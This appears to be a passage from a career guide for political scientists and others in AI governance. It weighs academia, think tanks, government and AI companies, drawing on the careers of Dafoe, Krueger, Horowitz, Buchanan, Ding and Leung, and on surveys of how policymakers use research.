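
Officials have the least freedom to choose questions or publish answers. Their superiors assign the work, and a change of president can reverse the position they have to defend. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The Court left open whether this applies to teaching and scholarship by professors at public universities.

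People who have held the highest security clearances generally have to submit related writing for government review for the rest of their lives. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government didn't claim that the book contained secrets. Officials without clearances have more freedom to publish, but they usually need approval to write about their agency's work, and federal ethics rules limit outside pay for such writing.

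Career officials have been able to give unwelcome advice in private because they are protected against dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, that would make career staff who influence policy easier to dismiss. People who work on AI rules are likely candidates.

In return, officials see information that others don't, such as intelligence reports, companies' confidential safety documents and the positions of other governments. An outsider might spend a year estimating how many advanced chips are being smuggled into China, while an official with the right clearance can read the current estimate in an afternoon. But the official can't cite it in public, so people who hear the conclusion have to take it on trust.

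### Whom the public trusts

American adults are mostly confident that scientists in general act in the public's interest, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by Transformer. When Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans in 2018 whom they trusted to develop AI in the public interest, university researchers and the US military ranked highest, each trusted by about half the public. But in Pew polling from 2024, majorities of both the public and AI experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

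A university title probably adds credibility with a general audience. Researchers at university centres such as CSET can share that benefit without being on the tenure track.

### What policymakers read

Policymakers are a different audience. The political scientists Paul Avey and Michael Desch surveyed current and former senior officials who had made national security decisions in the State Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and elsewhere. They approached 915 people, and 234 replied. TRIP's *Policymaker Report 2011* describes the survey's design, and Avey and Desch published the main article in 2014. Respondents followed academic research and wanted scholars' expertise on particular subjects, but the results cast doubt on how useful they found the discipline's most technical methods, according to a summary by the Center for Political Studies (2018). The gap between what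 scholars produced and what officials needed was widest at the top of government. It was also wider among officials with more education, as LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014) notes, so ignorance of the methods doesn't explain it.

The survey is old, and most respondents were senior people from the Defense Department. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* points out that junior staff across government also use research, perhaps more often. Later surveys in the series added trade and development officials, but low response rates have become a problem. In 2022, only 291 of the 3,579 people contacted answered, about 8%, according to TRIP's *Policymaker Report 2022*. People who like professors are also probably more likely to answer a professor's survey.

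Citations avoid that problem because they record what people did. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), matched scientific papers to 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 ideological think tanks. The share of policy documents that cited any science rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones, and left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones.

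The two sides also cited mostly different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both, less than half the share expected by chance. In one pair of think-tank reports on the minimum wage, the left-leaning report cited research on who gains, the right-leaning report cited research on lost jobs, and only one paper out of 62 appeared in both.

These numbers don't measure influence. A staffer can cite a paper to defend a decision already made, or learn a lot from a phone call and cite nothing. Furnas and colleagues also left out centrist and nonpartisan think tanks, which is how many AI governance organisations would describe themselves. The results still suggest that being good isn't enough for an article to reach both parties. A professor who wants to reach both should brief staff from each, as Zhang did with a bipartisan caucus.

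### How CSET's work reached Congress

CSET's early work on export controls is the case people in AI governance most often cite as a success. The centre opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence agencies' research arm. Its researchers traced the supply chain for advanced chips and found that a few companies in the United States and allied countries made the equipment China would need to produce its own. By the end of 2019, CSET's Saif Khan was arguing that these countries should restrict sales of that equipment.

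CSET put this into short briefs that congressional staffers could use, and its researchers later testified. Matheny and Khan moved to the White House under President Biden. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The case shows that a university centre can have detailed work ready before most policymakers want it, but not that CSET caused the controls. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China, and had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many chips. Officials might have reached the same policy without CSET, perhaps with worse technical detail. The case is also a single success picked out afterwards, with no record of the careful briefs that went unused. The guide that recounts it comes from 80,000 Hours, which has had the same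 major funder as CSET. The case is even weaker evidence for someone considering the tenure track, because CSET didn't judge its staff by journal articles.

### Krueger's case for a faculty post

David Krueger, a technical AI safety researcher, made a well-known argument for choosing academia over an AI company in *AI x-risk reduction*, a 2021 post written after he accepted a faculty job at Cambridge. Krueger argued that a professorship at a leading university carries more status, and that many academics suspect company researchers of having sold out. Companies also discourage outspoken advocacy and are unlikely to support rules that threaten their business. He estimated that a professor could train about ten new researchers in five years, compared with three for someone in industry.

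Later accounts support the point about companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. One commenter who disagreed with much of Krueger's post still found its argument about advocacy the most persuasive part.

Other objections are stronger. Another commenter said a tenure-track job at a top-20 university is very hard to get. Krueger answered that he had been willing to go anywhere in the world and would have accepted a university ranked between 50th and 100th. He also said the choice depended on how soon powerful AI would arrive, and he expected academia to prove clearly better within five to ten years. Those who expect AI to replace top researchers in 2027 would now have little time to benefit.

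Krueger has since acted on the argument. The biography published with *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) lists him as a professor in Montreal and founding chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit formed to help society confront the risks of AI. His reasoning only partly applies to a political scientist, whose main alternative is usually a think tank or government. A think tank may welcome advocacy that a company would forbid, and its staff can start advocating without waiting for tenure.

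### Is the research too abstract?

Some advocates think the field of AI governance does too much research, and that most of its papers are too abstract to change any law. A paper that sorts the risks of AI into categories helps only if someone derives a proposal from it, someone else drafts a bill, an advocate gets a congressional office to read the bill, and Congress passes it. If each of those four steps had a 50% chance of success, one paper in sixteen would lead to a new law. Meanwhile, many congressional offices lack basic facts about AI that someone could explain in a conversation. These advocates conclude that many researchers should become advocates too.

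The usual reply is that officials draw on foundational work years later. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The few papers that both parties cite tend to be older, more prominent among scientists, and less likely to be working papers than those only one party cites. Policy documents typically cited the papers in this comparison around a decade after publication. Think-tank reports that drew on papers cited by both sides received 36.9% more citations from other policy documents, after adjusting for topic, year and think tank. The study is correlational, so the difference may arise because better think tanks choose better papers.

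However, a decade is a long time to wait in AI policy, and computer science papers won support from both parties at only 20 to 25% of the rate expected by chance. CSET's work was early, but it named particular machines, the countries that made them and a power that governments already had, so it is also a poor argument for abstract work.

The advocates are therefore right about much current work, but their remedy goes too far, because an advocate without a sound proposal has little to offer a congressional office. Researchers can address much of the complaint by deciding at the start which official could use the answer and what that official has the power to do. A think-tank analyst usually has to do this to get funded. An assistant professor can do it too, if the question also interests the scholars who will review the tenure file.

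## Moving between universities, institutes, government and companies

Many people in AI governance change employers every few years, and some work for two at once. Allan Dafoe, who has done both, taught at Yale, ran a research centre at Oxford, and has worked since 2021 for the AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind.

### Dafoe's path to DeepMind

Dafoe wanted to study AI as an undergraduate, long before political science departments took much interest in it. He began a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell because the name sounded broad enough. But the department studied how people's choices shape particular technologies, and he wanted to explain long trends that nobody seemed to control, such as the steady growth of computing power. He told this story in two podcast interviews, Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018) and a longer one with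 80,000 Hours in 2025.

Dafoe switched to political science and took his PhD at Berkeley. He says his doctoral research was about great-power politics, war and peace, but *Allan Dafoe*, a biography from the University of California institute IGCC, gives the topic as deterring terrorism. At Yale he studied why great powers stay at peace and how concern for reputation and honour can lead to war. He also taught an advanced statistics course for PhD students, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. He planned to turn to AI once he had tenure.

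In the meantime, Dafoe reassured friends that there was still time, because computers couldn't beat people at the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. Dafoe decided not to wait and contacted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

His biographies give different dates for when he left Yale. The Oxford Martin School says he was a professor at Yale "before 2016", which is too early. He taught a course there in 2016 with help from Baobao Zhang, and was still an assistant professor there in 2017 while holding a research affiliation at Oxford. By May 2018, Wiblin and Harris were introducing him as a senior research fellow at Oxford. He probably left Yale in 2017 or early 2018, after his research changed subject in 2016.

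Dafoe gave up his chance of tenure at Yale only after he had collaborators and a second institution behind his new work, which matters to anyone thinking of copying him. He started an AI research group at Yale in 2016, and a programme at Oxford followed in 2017. In 2018 these became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with almost a dozen people. GovAI dates its founding to the 2016 Yale group.

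### His advice to political scientists

In the 2018 interview, Dafoe advised political scientists to present AI as a case of something their discipline already studies. He suggested technologies with both civilian and military uses, government support for strategic industries, and past attempts at international cooperation. A student could write about the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, and draw lessons for AI. Dafoe had found professors at Oxford and Yale who would supervise such projects if the student framed them well.

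This is still good advice, because departments advertise by subfield and rarely ask for AI. But Dafoe also wanted researchers to choose methods to fit the question, even though it is hard to run experiments or collect data on the future. An assistant professor who does that takes a bigger risk, because reviewers who accept AI as a topic may still reject a paper that relies on unfamiliar kinds of evidence.

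Dafoe thought that moving into AI was safer than it looked, because governments, companies and philanthropies all wanted experts, and that capable people from other backgrounds could retrain within a year. In the 2025 interview, he and his host agreed that those who joined early had done well. Newcomers now face far more competition. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI received about 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and hosted 81 people on its three-month fellowships.

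### Why GovAI left Oxford

When Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind in 2021, he hoped to keep his Oxford post. Oxford told GovAI that he couldn't hold both positions, and GovAI could only remain part of the university if he did, so it became an independent nonprofit. It had already considered leaving because it expected less administration outside the university and most of its members worked elsewhere. Ben Garfinkel took over as director, and Dafoe stayed on as president.

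A university centre can depend on one person's appointment, so it helps to ask whose before joining. Researchers at GovAI, for example, saw their employer leave Oxford because of one person's career move.

A critic also objected to the new arrangement because an employee of DeepMind would be helping to lead an organisation that studied how to regulate AI companies, and regulation could cost DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, a great deal of money. GovAI's research agenda at the time included the question of when a state should take control of such companies. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decision concerned. It also planned a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia, and it took no money from private companies. The critic wanted a permanent ban on company money, because the hope of a future grant can influence research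 today.

GovAI's published conflict-of-interest policy is out of date, as it still describes a temporary sponsorship by another charity and names Dafoe as chair of the advisory board. It requires people with a moderate or strong conflict to withdraw from a decision, and those with a strong conflict must also not share their opinions. GovAI "does not currently accept" donations from for-profit organisations, so the policy leaves room for it to accept them later.

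GovAI's recent practice is more reassuring. Dafoe is no longer on the board. GovAI's *Team* page listed him as an affiliate in November 2026, although the Oxford Martin School still describes him as a board member. The funders named in the annual report are Coefficient Giving, two smaller philanthropic funders and individual donors. None of the four board members works for an AI company. Three work at universities if CSET counts as one, so GovAI may have missed its target for academia, but the critic was not worried about that.

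GovAI still has other connections with companies. Four of its affiliates, including Dafoe, work at Google DeepMind, and its researchers advise AI companies on their safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set limits on the risks they will accept. Withdrawing from a decision keeps a person from voting on a particular hire or report, but it does much less about an outlook that colleagues come to share over years of working together.

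### Working inside an AI company

Before joining DeepMind, Dafoe advised its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and another cofounder, Shane Legg. He told 80,000 Hours that his advice would have more influence from inside the company, where he could understand the decisions they faced and reach more of the people making them. He thinks that in a crisis much depends on who is present and which ideas they bring. He also admires Hassabis and Legg, and wants leaders who take safety seriously to succeed. His team tests models for dangerous capabilities and contributed to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on extreme risks.

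Dafoe was praising people who employ him, and outsiders can't easily check this argument. They can read the framework, but they can't see which of his recommendations the company turned down.

Dafoe's own academic work gives another reason for doubt. He has long argued that military and economic competition pushes groups to adopt technologies they might prefer to refuse. If that is true of AI, a cautious chief executive may have little freedom to follow cautious advice. Dafoe also thinks individuals matter more at pivotal moments, and he may be right that this is one, but that view is in tension with his argument about competition.

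Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in August 2026, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition leads every leading company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would be too damaging. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic soon after Benton and gave a similar warning. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, the new development was that important staff who were staying publicly agreed. People who agree on how serious the danger is can therefore still disagree about where to work.

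In October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced models (Bengio, 2026). He addressed his letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had played down the dangers for years because he loved his research and couldn't face the thought that it might do harm. Employees who like their jobs and own company shares have at least as much reason to deceive themselves about the dangers. But Bengio was a professor during those years, so leaving a company doesn't entirely prevent this self-deception.

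Neither side can show what would have happened if its people had chosen differently. Dafoe's argument is most convincing for someone the chief executive already consults. A political scientist who joins a company's policy team straight after a PhD won't have that access, and may need permission to publish. For most people in that position, a better first job is at an outside evaluator or a government institute, where they can learn a lot about the companies without depending on one for a salary.

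### Four other careers

Michael Horowitz was an established professor at the University of Pennsylvania when he joined the Pentagon in 2022. He already knew how it worked because he had spent a year there about a decade earlier. He worked on its policy for autonomous weapons, a subject he had studied for years, later became a deputy assistant secretary of defense, and returned to Penn in 2024. This is the safest way for an academic to enter government, but it requires tenure.

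Ben Buchanan had a less secure university post, teaching at Georgetown off the tenure track. He also worked at CSET before joining the Biden White House, where he became special adviser on AI. When the administration ended in January 2025, he moved to a faculty post at Johns Hopkins. He had published two books on cybersecurity before entering government, and a third, written with Andrew Imbrie about AI, came out in 2022 while he was there. These books gave a university a reason to hire him afterwards.

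Jeffrey Ding moved from GovAI to the tenure track and is an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University. His first book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, examines how earlier industrial revolutions changed the balance of power and applies the findings to AI. Dafoe recommended very similar research in 2018. Ding now sits on GovAI's board, so he still has a say in a think tank while working as a professor.

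Jade Leung helped found and lead GovAI, then went to OpenAI, where she led a governance team. She now advises the UK prime minister on AI and is chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Her experience at OpenAI probably helped, because an institute that tests models needs people who know how developers work.

All four are well known because their moves worked. Official biographies leave out the jobs people failed to get, and an official who wanted to return to research but found no opening won't appear on a university's website. Nobody seems to have counted how many people attempt these moves, so no success rate is available.

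The nearest figure comes from GovAI, which reports that about 60% of its fellowship alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields. But GovAI chooses its fellows from a very large pool, and many of them would have done well without the fellowship. The figure also includes people taking their first job in the field, so it doesn't measure how easily an experienced professor or official can change employers.

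### Leave, affiliations and outside work

A tenured professor usually enters government on a leave of absence. The university keeps the post open but stops paying the salary, and many universities limit this leave to two years. Federal agencies can also borrow academics under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, typically for up to two years with a possible extension to four. The academic can stay on the university's payroll while the agency covers some or all of the cost. An assistant professor may be able to use either arrangement, but first needs to settle what happens to the tenure clock.

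Think tanks lend people to government too. GovAI has sent staff, full-time or part-time, to Britain's technology department and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A scholar on a year-long GovAI contract can try government this way without having to find a new job until the contract ends.

An affiliation is a title that lets someone take part in an institution's work, often without pay. Dafoe works at DeepMind and, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe*, is also a visiting fellow at Oxford. Oxford objected to him holding a university appointment alongside his DeepMind job, but a visiting fellow doesn't run a centre. Zhang is a full-time professor at Syracuse and an affiliate of GovAI. Affiliations help people keep collaborators and are easy for either side to end, but they don't offer a job to come back to.

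Some people hold two substantial posts at once. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Robert Trager leads GovAI's work on international governance, co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and is a senior research fellow at Oxford's school of government. Universities tend to accept a second post at a nonprofit more readily than one at a company. Anyone combining two jobs should get written confirmation of whether losing one would affect the other.

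Professors can also advise a company or an agency without leaving their university. Many American universities allow about one day a week of outside work if faculty disclose it. Dafoe was in roughly this position when he informally advised Hassabis and Legg. A professor who accepts a fee from an AI company should mention it in any related article, as they would a grant.

Former officials without a recent research record can return to universities as professors of practice, but these openings are too few to count on when leaving a permanent job. RAND runs its own graduate school, so researchers there can also be professors, which is a rarer combination. Lennart Heim, who studies the computing power behind AI, holds both roles.

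### Getting back onto the tenure track

Moves between think tanks and government are usually the easiest to reverse, because both want people who can brief a decision-maker and write a clear memo. People can also leave companies for either, as Leung and Benton did. US officials who own shares in an AI company generally have to sell them or stay out of decisions that would affect the company, so someone planning to move from a company into government should check the rules before accepting more stock.

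Returning to the tenure track after resigning from a university is much harder. Hiring committees judge candidates mainly by their published research, and an official's best work may be classified or appear under someone else's name. Company researchers can have the same problem if their employer keeps the work private. A person who has been away for several years is also at a disadvantage for both junior and tenured posts. Departments filling a junior post can choose a recent PhD with new articles, while a tenured post requires a record that the person had no time to build.

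A researcher who leaves for a government job will have a gap in publications longer than the job itself. Suppose an assistant professor resigns in January 2027 with no papers under review, spends three years in government and starts research again in January 2030. If the next paper takes six months to write and another 17 to be accepted by a journal, as in the earlier example of a paper on a proposed rule, the professor will have no new article accepted until December 2031, nearly five years after resigning.

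The professor could shorten the gap by submitting several papers before leaving and arranging for coauthors to handle the revisions. Taking leave instead of resigning would be safer still, even if it meant a shorter government post.
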